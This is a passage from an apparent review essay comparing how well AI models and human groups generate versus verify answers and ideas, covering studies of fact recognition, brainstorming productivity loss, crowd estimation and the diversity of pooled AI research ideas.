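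Every model learned to recognise the invented facts before it could state them. At some points during training, a model checked answers well above chance but could supply almost none. The gap shrank with more training, and faster in larger models, although one of the smallest never closed it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined slowly and levelled off. This suggests that the gap is widest for facts that a model has only partly learned or partly forgotten.

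Changing a fact nearly reversed the result. The researchers rewrote the training sentences to give a new answer, and the models soon stopped stating the old one. But when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old and the new. The training sentences never told them that the old answer was now wrong. Current commercial models made similar mistakes with the weekly American music chart. They rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later. When facts have changed, an overseer may do better by asking the model for its own answer and comparing it with the one being checked.

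Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on stock index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They report the gap as checking accuracy minus answering accuracy, which differs from both gaps defined earlier. This measure can mislead because random guessing gets half the checks right but almost none of the answers. The last column of the table, calculated here from answering accuracy, gives the expected checking accuracy of a model that checks perfectly when it can state the answer and guesses otherwise.

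| Model | States the answer | Accepts correct answers | Rejects wrong answers | Checking accuracy | Expected with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

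For five of the six models, the last two columns differ by two points or less. On average across the three topics, these models seem to recognise hardly any more facts than they can state. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest reported gap, at 39 points, but it is worse than chance at checking.

The averages hide some cases where a model checks better than it produces. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time but checked scores with 84% accuracy, above the 75% expected if it guessed whenever it didn't know the score. This fits the training experiments, since a model might have half learned the scores of older games.

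Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not help much. It accepted 90% of correct answers instead of 82%, but also 39% of wrong ones instead of 36%. The ratio of true to false acceptance rates, which sets the precision ceiling, stayed at about 2.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratio was already 4.8 at low effort, so the choice of model mattered far more than reasoning effort.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the earlier trivia result may have occurred because the models had already learned the facts thoroughly. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-2 72B got only 41% of the trivia questions right. A difference in method probably matters too. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own wrong answers, which it presumably found plausible, while Davidson and colleagues made up the wrong answers themselves. An overseer who uses a model to check its own work faces the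 harder case, which is the one Song and colleagues tested.

### Judgment in open-ended research

Research ideas have no answer key. One view is that judgment is now what limits AI in research, because a model can easily produce a thousand ideas, a few of which may be good, but can't pick out the good ones. A poor final choice wouldn't prove this, since the model may not have produced any good ideas.

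The best evidence for this view comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them. The test used 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five, so the model had written some proposals that the researchers considered clearly better than others. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal in about 77% of pairs. The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, chose it in 60%, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance.

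The margin of error for each model was about ten points. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. The standard is only what researchers prefer, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work. Even experts found the task hard. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals and dropped judgments they were unsure of.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found much better judgment in research where results come back quickly. It used eight machine learning problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, with 40 hours on one graphics processor. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient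 as the best expert attempt, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. With only eight problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

This is strong evidence against the idea that models lack research judgment in general, but it doesn't measure the gap, because the score combines proposing experiments with interpreting them. The models also had a lot of help with checking, since every submission received a reliable score, usually within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert level. The drop was not statistically significant, and the lower figure understates how the model would compare with people in the same position, because the experts had worked with the scores.

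The transcripts show a more specific weakness in judgment. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had no good way to tell a real improvement from luck. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

In another part of the study, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results, using the experiments' descriptions and earlier results from the same run. The best predictions were about halfway in accuracy between simply repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. A model that predicts well can skip experiments that are unlikely to help, but these models still needed to run many of them.

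The study is less informative about original ideas, because an AI reviewer found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions or in the human submissions. The evidence so far suggests that current models choose well among known techniques when an experiment can correct them, but judge poorly from a written proposal alone.

### Where the gap is large, small or negative

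The gap tends to be large when a check takes a few definite steps that the model can carry out. Besides Sudoku, Wei mentions questions that take hundreds of web pages to answer but only a quick search to confirm. The gap also tends to be large for software with good tests, because running the tests replaces most of the judgment. Models may also check writing better than they produce it, though the gap is hard to measure. Davidson and colleagues note that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it.

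The gap between checking and producing is small when checking means doing the work again. Wei's examples are adding two 900-digit numbers and following someone else's data-processing program line by line. The gap is also small for facts that a model knows thoroughly or not at all, since it can then either both answer and check or do neither.

Verification can be harder than generation when a claim is easy to make but hard to test. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet proposed in one sentence can take years to evaluate. If a program has hidden faults and the overseer can't safely run it, Leike suggests that writing it again may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

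## Experiments on human groups that produce and choose ideas

Psychologists have been pooling people's ideas since the 1950s, when they began to test a popular method called brainstorming.

### Brainstorming and its first test

Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, popularized brainstorming with the book *Applied Imagination*. The four rules of brainstorming are to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, criticize nothing, and combine or improve others' suggestions. Osborn reasoned that a longer list contains more good ideas, and that people hold ideas back when they expect criticism. In the 1957 edition, Osborn added that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

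Taylor, Berry and Block tested that claim in 1958. They had people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either in groups of four or alone. Then they sorted the people who had worked alone into sets of four, called *nominal groups*, and combined each set's ideas, counting repeated ideas only once. A nominal group's score shows what four people would produce if talking to each other neither helped nor hurt. According to Diehl and Stroebe's *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (1987), the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the *interacting groups*, whose members had talked. Osborn had claimed an advantage of about that size for the interacting groups.

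Nominal groups did better in 18 of the 22 later experiments that Diehl and Stroebe list. The other four, which all used pairs, found no difference. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) reports that the loss grows with group size. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* (Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy, 2018) puts the output of groups of four at about half that of nominal groups.

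The evidence on quality was less clear. Nominal groups did better in all six experiments that added up the ratings of every idea, but that sum mostly reflects the number of ideas. Average quality did not differ consistently. It seems that nominal groups usually had more good ideas because they had more ideas overall.

### Why interacting groups produce less

Researchers had three main explanations for the loss, and Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to separate them.

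The first experiment tested *free riding*, the possibility that people work less hard when their ideas are pooled and nobody can tell who contributed what. Forty-eight schoolboys suggested ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers, either alone or in groups of four. The researchers told half the boys that each boy's own ideas would be assessed, and the other half that only the pooled ideas of four people would be assessed.

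Individual assessment raised the average number of ideas from 24 to 32 in interacting groups and from 65 to 84 in nominal groups. But interacting groups with individual assessment still produced only about half as many ideas as nominal groups without it, whose members could have made less effort. Whether people worked alone or together accounted for 83% of the variance in the number of ideas, and the type of assessment accounted for 8%.

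This was the only one of the four experiments in which the researchers rated the ideas. With individual assessment, nominal groups produced 13.3 good ideas on average and interacting groups produced 3.0. The number of good ideas correlated so strongly with the total number of ideas (0.82) that Diehl and Stroebe didn't think further ratings were worth the effort.

The second experiment tested whether fear of evaluation makes people keep ideas to themselves despite the rule against criticism. Thirty-six students brainstormed alone. Some believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas, and others believed that a video of the session would be used in psychology classes. Either belief cut the average from about 47 ideas per topic to about 26.

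That shows fear can suppress ideas, but not that it explains the loss in groups. If members of an interacting group already fear each other's judgment, an added threat should hurt them less than it hurts people working alone. Diehl and Stroebe tested this in a third experiment with 64 students. The threat reduced the output of interacting groups by 5.5 ideas, down from 43.5, and that of nominal groups by 20, down from 92. The difference was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. With only two groups in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so it is weak evidence against this explanation.

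The last explanation is *production blocking*, which means that people have to wait their turn to speak because only one person can speak at a time. Nobody can remove this limit from a conversation, so Diehl and Stroebe imposed it on people in separate rooms. Sixty students took part in sets of four. In three of the five conditions, each student had a microphone and four lights that showed who was speaking. Some students could speak only when no other light was on.

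| Condition | Has to wait | Hears the others | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interacting group | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 102.7 |
| Alone, no lights | No | No | 106.0 |

Having to wait cut the students' output by more than half, even when they couldn't hear each other. Whether they had to wait accounted for 96% of the variance between the five conditions, and hearing the others made no significant difference. Each condition had only three sets of four students, but the effect is far too large to be due to chance. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), a thesis that tested 171 students, also found that having to wait ("production blocking") reduced the number of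 ideas, while outside evaluation had no significant effect.

Talk filled only 73% of the session, so the groups weren't short of time. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in memory, so someone who is waiting to speak can't develop the next one. They also suggest that a person alone with a microphone for 15 minutes feels obliged to keep going, while a group member can sit back and let others talk. Later work by Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) supports the first explanation. In *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, they conclude that blocking interferes with the thinking that produces ideas.

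Free riding probably also contributes. All the students in the fourth experiment expected to be assessed individually, so the results can't show how much more groups lose when nobody expects that.

### What other people's ideas do

If waiting is the main problem, groups should recover once members no longer take turns. Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020), in *Group Creativity*, report that the loss disappears when people type their ideas into a shared system or pass written notes around. Seeing others' ideas can even lead people to ideas they probably wouldn't have had alone. Paulus and colleagues describe a short workshop in which written notes yielded twice as many ideas as talking.

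Other people's ideas can also narrow a person's thinking, which psychologists call *fixation*. If the first suggestion for improving a university is about parking, the next few may be about parking too. Fradera (2011), in *Stuck on your ideas*, distinguishes fixation from social causes of poor group performance, such as reluctance to offer wild ideas in public. Social rules such as anonymous contribution can reduce that reluctance, but anonymous ideas can still cause fixation. Paulus and colleagues add that pressure to agree can make a group settle quickly on a few superficial ideas.

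Fixation may be harder to notice than blocking, because blocking visibly shortens the list of ideas, while fixation can leave a long list of ideas that are nearly the same.

Whether stimulation or fixation is stronger seems to depend on what people do with the ideas they receive. Rietzschel and Nijstad cite research from 2011 in which groups that actively combined and built on earlier ideas outperformed groups that did not. This may partly reflect ability, since better groups may find building on ideas easier. Paulus and colleagues point out that people who exchange ideas by computer can also ignore each other. They then avoid fixation, but they are effectively working as a nominal group.

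### Choosing from the list

Diehl and Stroebe concluded from their results that people should develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. This advice is sensible only if groups are good at evaluating ideas, which their experiments did not test.

*Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) did test it, in an experiment that Rietzschel's dissertation describes in detail. Students at the University of Amsterdam, in 42 groups of three, suggested ways to improve teaching in their psychology department and then picked the four best ideas. Members of interacting groups did both tasks together, while members of nominal groups worked alone. A trained rater scored each idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility, without knowing which kind of group it came from. In the table, "good" ideas scored above the study's average on both. The rows for chosen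 ideas cover each group's three favorites.

| | Interacting groups | Nominal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas | 27.5 | 57.1 |
| Good ideas | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| Originality of all ideas | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| Originality of chosen ideas | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Feasibility of all ideas | 3.94 | 3.69 |
| Feasibility of chosen ideas | 3.77 | 3.85 |

Nominal groups had three times as many good ideas, but the ideas they chose were no better. Neither kind of group clearly beat chance, because the chosen ideas did not differ significantly in quality from the average of the pool, which is what random picks would match on average. The number of good ideas available was unrelated to the originality of the choice (a correlation of 0.02) or its feasibility (0.09). The pool's average originality did predict the originality of the choice (0.32), and its average feasibility predicted the feasibility of the choice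 (0.41), as they would if people had picked at random.

Discussing the choice made students more satisfied with the chosen ideas but didn't make the choice measurably better. On a nine-point scale, their satisfaction averaged 7.4 in interacting groups and 6.6 in nominal groups.

However, each member of a nominal group saw only their own ideas, roughly 20 of them, while members of an interacting group chose from all 27. The total of 57 existed only after the researchers pooled the nominal group members' lists, so it isn't surprising that the larger number didn't improve the choice. It is still surprising that selection was so close to chance.

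Rietzschel reviews two earlier experiments that avoid this problem, and a larger pool of ideas led to better choices in only one of them. In both, people produced ideas either together or alone, and then met to choose from the full list. In Faure's 2004 experiment, each person first named five favorites and the group then chose three from these. Groups whose members had worked alone had produced more ideas and more original ones, but their final choices were no better than those of groups that had worked together. In a 2003 experiment by Putman and Paulus, groups chose five ideas directly, and those whose members had worked alone chose more original ones. Even so, the average originality of their choices was only 60% to 70% of the average for the five most original ideas.

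The Amsterdam students may have picked ideas that would solve their own problems, since many of them complained about particular courses while choosing. Rietzschel tested this with another 30 students, who each chose four ideas from a list written by someone in the first experiment. Half of them were explicitly told to choose original and feasible ideas. They reported following the instructions, but their choices were no more original or feasible than the average idea on the list. This makes it less likely that the first group had misunderstood the task, though the study was small.

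### A preference for safe ideas

The students who got no criteria reported relying much more on feasibility (3.6 on a five-point scale) than on originality (1.7). Stroebe and colleagues found the same preference in their research on selection. Rietzschel and Nijstad attribute it to uncertainty about whether original ideas will work, whereas familiar ideas are known to be practical. The main experiment in Amsterdam doesn't show this preference, since the interacting groups chose ideas slightly more original and slightly less feasible than their average idea.

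Most people prefer safe ideas. This is a problem for pooling because, as Rietzschel and Nijstad point out, majority voting tends to strengthen a bias that most individuals already have.

Experience may not make people better at selecting ideas either. Rietzschel cites Dean Keith Simonton's research on scientists and writers, who were not very good at recognising their own best ideas and did not get better at it over their careers.

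*Selecting Open Innovation Ideas in Teams vs. Nominal Groups* reports an experiment in which teams chose better than individuals when the list of ideas was short or when everyone had the same information. There was no significant difference when the list was long or when members had different information, which weakens the case for using a team to sift a very large pool. However, longer lists were associated with better choices overall, which gives some support to Osborn's idea that quantity helps.

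### Groups that start alone

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) report more encouraging results for groups in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*. They argue that a company would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 decent ones, so researchers should measure the best ideas instead of the average.

The 44 participants came from a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania and had training in generating ideas. Groups of four invented products for students, such as sports equipment or things for a dorm room. In the *team* condition, they worked together for 30 minutes. In the *hybrid* condition, they worked alone for 10 minutes, ranked their own ideas, and then worked together for 20. In both conditions, each group finished by agreeing on its five best ideas. Everyone took part in both conditions, which reduces the effect of differences in ability.

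Girotra and colleagues also measured quality more carefully than most earlier researchers, who had often used one or two raters. On scales from 1 to 10, at least 20 business students rated the commercial value of each of the 443 ideas, and at least 44 college students rated how likely they were to buy each product.

| | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Business value, all ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 |
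| Business value, five best ideas produced | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Business value, ideas selected | 4.63 | 4.77 |
| Purchase intent, all ideas | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Purchase intent, five best ideas produced | 6.20 | 5.30 |
| Purchase intent, ideas selected | 4.95 | 4.63 |

Working alone for ten minutes led hybrid groups to produce 2.4 times as many ideas, and their ideas were better on average. Their lead was larger among the five best ideas, at 0.85 points of business value. The higher average accounts for about a third of that lead. Most of the rest probably comes from having more ideas, since a group with only 12 ideas has to use nearly half of them to fill its top five.

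Most of this advantage disappeared when groups selected ideas. Hybrid groups' selected ideas scored 0.32 points higher on purchase intent but did not differ significantly in business value.

Girotra and colleagues also conclude that hybrid groups recognised good ideas better than teams did. They compared the participants' rankings with the outside ratings and found correlations of 0.16 and 0.18 for hybrid groups, against 0.08 and 0.10 for teams. All of these are low, and the evidence for a difference is weak. Only the hybrid correlations are significantly above zero, but the reported significance levels imply about 235 ranked ideas for the hybrid groups and only 48 for the teams. With 48 ideas, even a correlation of 0.18 would not have been significant.

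The same imbalance affects the figures for selected ideas. Eleven groups choosing five ideas in each condition would select at most 110, but the number of ratings corresponds to about 280 ideas. The hybrid figures therefore probably include ideas that people ranked while still alone. If so, they cover most of the ideas that hybrid groups produced, which would explain why the selected ideas look so average. They would also be weak evidence about the groups' final five.

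The rankings people made alone predicted the outside ratings better than either kind of group's rankings did. Group discussion seems, if anything, to have made the judgments worse. Paulus and colleagues hold that groups evaluate ideas better face to face than by computer, but groups meeting either way could still judge ideas worse than individuals do.

The experiment also tested Osborn's advice to build on other people's ideas. Judges classified each product idea in three ways, for example by type, sport and main benefit, and counted how many of these it shared with the previous idea. Teams' ideas scored 2.41 out of 3 on this measure of similarity, against 2.20 for hybrid groups. Greater similarity did not lead to more ideas or better ones, and by one measure of quality it made them worse. The similarity score doesn't distinguish an improvement on an idea from a near copy, so it may reflect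 fixation as much as building.

The results from Amsterdam and Pennsylvania differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that working alone greatly increased the number of good ideas, and that people were poor at recognising them. Several differences between the studies could explain where their results diverge. Members of the Pennsylvania hybrid groups met and saw each other's ideas, while members of the Amsterdam nominal groups never did. The Pennsylvania students had training in product design and were judging products meant for people like themselves. Purchase intent may also be easier for students to predict than a rater's score for originality. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matter.

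### Judgments with a true answer

Rietzschel and Nijstad explain that groups usually beat individuals on questions whose answer can be shown to be right, because only one member has to find the answer and the others will recognise it. The group gains coverage and loses almost nothing at selection. This works for puzzles whose solution is obvious once somebody says it, but choosing a creative idea is a matter of judgment. Nobody can demonstrate which idea is best, so a member who has found it may not be able to convince the others.

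Evidence can also reduce the advantage of working separately. In *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*, McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004) studied groups that had to work out a hidden rule. Nominal groups produced more ideas, but their lead shrank late in the task as the evidence ruled out more possibilities.

Estimating a number falls between these cases. There is a true answer, but nobody may be able to prove it, so people average their guesses. A simple identity shows when this helps:

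(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

The first term on the right is the typical individual's squared error, and the second measures how much the guesses differ. The average guess therefore never has a larger squared error than the typical guess. For a given level of individual error, the average guess is more accurate when the crowd's members disagree more.

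Suppose the true value is 360 and four people guess 200, 260, 320 and 380. The average is 290, which is off by 70, while the typical individual error (the root mean square) is 97. The four then see each other's guesses and each moves halfway to the average, giving 245, 275, 305 and 335. The typical individual error falls to 78, but the average is still 290, and the true value now lies outside the range of guesses. Someone who saw only the second set would be more confident in the average without good reason.

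Jan Lorenz and colleagues observed this pattern in a 2011 experiment with 144 students in Zurich. The students answered factual questions several times, and some could see other people's answers between rounds. These students gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate.

Averaging answers can work better when small groups discuss the questions first. In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a live crowd of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants first answered alone, and then groups of five discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

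The two results are compatible. The students in Zurich saw only numbers, which can pull guesses together without giving anyone a reason to move toward the right answer. People in the discussion groups could explain how they reached their estimates, and others could drop a bad method or adopt a better one. By the identity, discussion helps when it reduces individual errors by more than it reduces disagreement. The groups also didn't hear each other, so a mistake in one could not spread to the rest.

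Discussion still has risks. Rietzschel and Nijstad note that groups often talk mainly about information every member already has, and reject views that threaten a consensus. Recording each person's judgment before the discussion preserves information and views that the group might otherwise overlook or reject.

The human evidence therefore favors having people produce ideas alone and then pool their lists, with any exchange in writing. There is little evidence that pooling judgments through discussion helps people choose among ideas, and a vote won't correct a preference that most voters share. Pooling judgments helps most clearly on questions with a true answer, especially when several small groups discuss their reasons separately and someone then averages their answers. So pooling more reliably helps people produce ideas than choose them, but this difference doesn't extend to every kind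 of verification.

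## Experiments on pooled AI ideas and solutions

Groups of people lose ideas mainly because members have to wait their turn to speak. AI models avoid this problem because a developer can run a thousand copies at once, and agents that do take turns can reread the whole conversation before each reply.

Fixation probably carries over to AI agents, because an agent that reads another agent's idea may copy it or vary it only slightly. Agents can also arrive at the same idea without communicating, to a much greater degree than people working alone, because copies of one model share all their training and different models share much of theirs. Running agents separately therefore doesn't guarantee the variety that a nominal group of people would have.

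### Problems with a right answer

Similarity among attempts does the least harm when a problem has a right answer, since one correct attempt is enough. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, grows when a model makes as many as 10,000 separate attempts at each problem. The models it tested are now old, so its figures are mainly of historical interest.

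| Model | Task | Coverage with fewer attempts | Coverage with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming | 0.02% (1 attempt) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Repairing real software | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |

For most models and tasks, coverage c after k attempts roughly followed the curve

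c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data, both negative. When coverage is close to 100%, this means that the failure rate falls as a power of k, the same form that Iyengar derives from differences in difficulty between problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a hundred times as many attempts cut the failure rate by a factor of 11.

Some of this coverage may be luck. On MATH, Brown and colleagues counted an attempt as correct if its final answer was right, and a weak model with 10,000 guesses will sometimes hit a small whole number by chance. They read 105 solutions with correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found valid reasoning in over 90%. But those problems were easier, grade-school ones, and Pythia-160M is a far weaker model. On the programming problems, where lucky guesses are much less likely, every Pythia model had zero coverage after 10,000 attempts.

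Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the software problems for a total of $10.80. One attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. This comparison assumes that the software's own tests can identify the attempt that works. On MATH, which has no such tests, the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% as the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000.

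### How similar open-ended answers are

Repeated answers matter more when the aim is variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as writing a motto or a product description. They had each model answer every request 50 times, and the main results cover 25 models. To compare answers, they used a program to convert each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts have nearly the same meaning.

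In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues pooled all the models' answers to a request and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight different models. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

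These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers have to be. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues reported that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of those pairs answer different requests, so they don't share a subject. A revised version of the paper describes this range as only a guide to the scale.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* by measuring the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of same-request pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. A good part of the similarity therefore comes from answering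 the same request, but the models also repeat themselves more than that would explain.

Schaeffer and colleagues counted ideas directly. They had 15 newer models write 750 metaphors about time, and used Claude Fable 5 to label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 81% of them, and in 90% of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Time was among the least varied of twelve topics, but the most common idea still accounted for nearly half of the classifiable answers across all twelve.

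Neither study shows that people's answers would be more varied. People have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues started collecting human answers, but suspected people had used AI to write most of them.

Jiang and colleagues also studied how well AI judges and reward models assess answers like these. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with the models' scores. The correlations were lower when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop is expected with any judge, since correlations shrink when there is less real difference to detect. It is still a practical problem, because choosing from a pool of decent ideas requires these fine distinctions.

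### Four thousand research ideas

The best-known evidence on pooled research ideas comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024). They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate about 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language technology. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 ideas per topic (5%) remained.

The low percentage partly reflects the size of the pool. Suppose a model has 200 ideas on a topic and proposes each equally often. The first 100 proposals will contain about 79 different ideas, but 4,000 proposals will contain only 200, or 5%. Consistent with this, *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) found that 69% of ideas were not duplicates when GPT-4o-mini generated about 100 per topic by a similar method. The two studies used different models,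 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the percentage of distinct ideas means little without the pool size. It also suggests that an overseer who keeps sampling will find many new ideas at first and very few later.

Si and colleagues then had an AI judge rank the ideas, and recruited over 100 researchers to write their own ideas or review the results. The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from AI. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers', and about as good overall.

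The AI judges did poorly. On ideas that human reviewers had rated near the top or bottom, the best AI judge agreed with people 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People agreed with each other only 56% of the time, so a better judge might not have scored much higher. When one of the researchers picked the best AI ideas by hand, only 17 of the 49 matched the AI judge's picks.

In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for human ideas on every measure, which erased the AI's lead, and human ideas scored higher on several measures.

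The human reviewers had therefore overrated the AI's ideas when they saw only the proposals. Verification by people, as well as by AI, may fail in this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer models may have better ideas, but the problem with judging ideas from proposals alone doesn't depend on the model.

### Agents that discuss their ideas

The experiments so far pooled separate answers. Two studies from 2026 had agents talk to each other, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

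*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 10,000 research proposals on 20 AI topics. In each session, a group of agents discussed a topic and produced one joint proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions per topic in each main condition, mostly with the model DeepSeek-V3, and measured how much the 50 proposals differed.

Their main measure is the Vendi score, an effective number of different proposals. It is computed from a table of the similarities between every pair of proposals, divided by the number of proposals. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that table, then

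Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

A set of fifty proposals scores 1 if they are all identical and 50 if they are completely unrelated. Chen and colleagues mostly found scores around 3. Proposals on one topic always resemble each other to some degree, as the metaphors about time did, so a score of 3 doesn't mean a group had only three ideas. The score is more useful for comparing conditions, and 87% of the time it matched expert judgments of which set was more diverse.

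Chen and colleagues report that effective diversity per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven. This figure is the Vendi score of the 50 proposals divided by the number of agents in each group. The score itself rose slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32. If it hadn't changed, the figure per agent would have dropped to 0.44 simply because the groups were larger. Still, more than doubling the number of agents increased diversity by only 7%. Each group also wrote just one proposal regardless of its size, so the result is only weak evidence about pools where every agent contributes its own ideas.

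The evidence that hierarchy narrows a pool of ideas is better, though incomplete. Groups in which a senior agent directed two others scored 2.29, while groups of equals who were told they were first-year PhD students scored 2.76. This may be because the other agents tended to build on the leader's ideas. In the transcripts, they opened replies with phrases such as "Building on..." in about 61% of the sessions with a leader, and phrases of disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. The final proposals often just recombined the leader's opening suggestions.

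The most relevant comparison is with senior agents who had no leader, but the paper reports their diversity score inconsistently. One table gives 3.09, and another implies about 1.66. The higher figure seems more likely, because new runs with less and more random word choice gave 3.39 and 3.45, while groups with a leader scored 2.79 in both. In those runs, having a leader cut diversity by roughly a fifth. Seniority alone doesn't explain the loss, because without a leader, agents described as senior researchers produced slightly more varied proposals than those described as junior.

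Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, compared the creativity of 4,541 ideas from AI teams with that of 341 ideas from human teams. The ideas addressed six problems, such as reducing plastic waste and living through a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". GPT-4.1 first rewrote every idea in the same style. Five people then rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where they came from. The researchers rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two to get a creativity score.

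AI teams scored 0.297 on average and human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.50 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference came from novelty, since the two were rated about equally useful. AI also had the higher cutoff for its top 5% of ideas, at 0.47 compared with 0.31 for humans. These cutoffs are a better guide than the single best ideas, where AI led by 58%, because there were 13 times as many AI ideas.

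Most of this lead does not come from teamwork, since single agents averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model. The best team arrangement for each model beat its single agent by 0.39 to 0.61 standard deviations. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers compared the best of several arrangements with a single-agent baseline of only 30 ideas per model. Teams of six GPT-4.1 agents did no better than teams of three.

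The way agents worked together affected scores for GPT-4.1, but hardly at all for o3 at high reasoning effort, which may already do much of the proposing and comparing of ideas internally. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed one new idea and compared it with the existing ones. Teams that generated and rated ideas without discussing them scored 0.212, below the 0.253 of a single agent. If those teams submitted their highest-rated ideas, choosing among several ideas did worse than taking the first one. That would fit the other evidence that models are poor judges of ideas, although the single agent's prompt or the small number of its ideas could also explain the difference.

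### Better ideas and narrower pools

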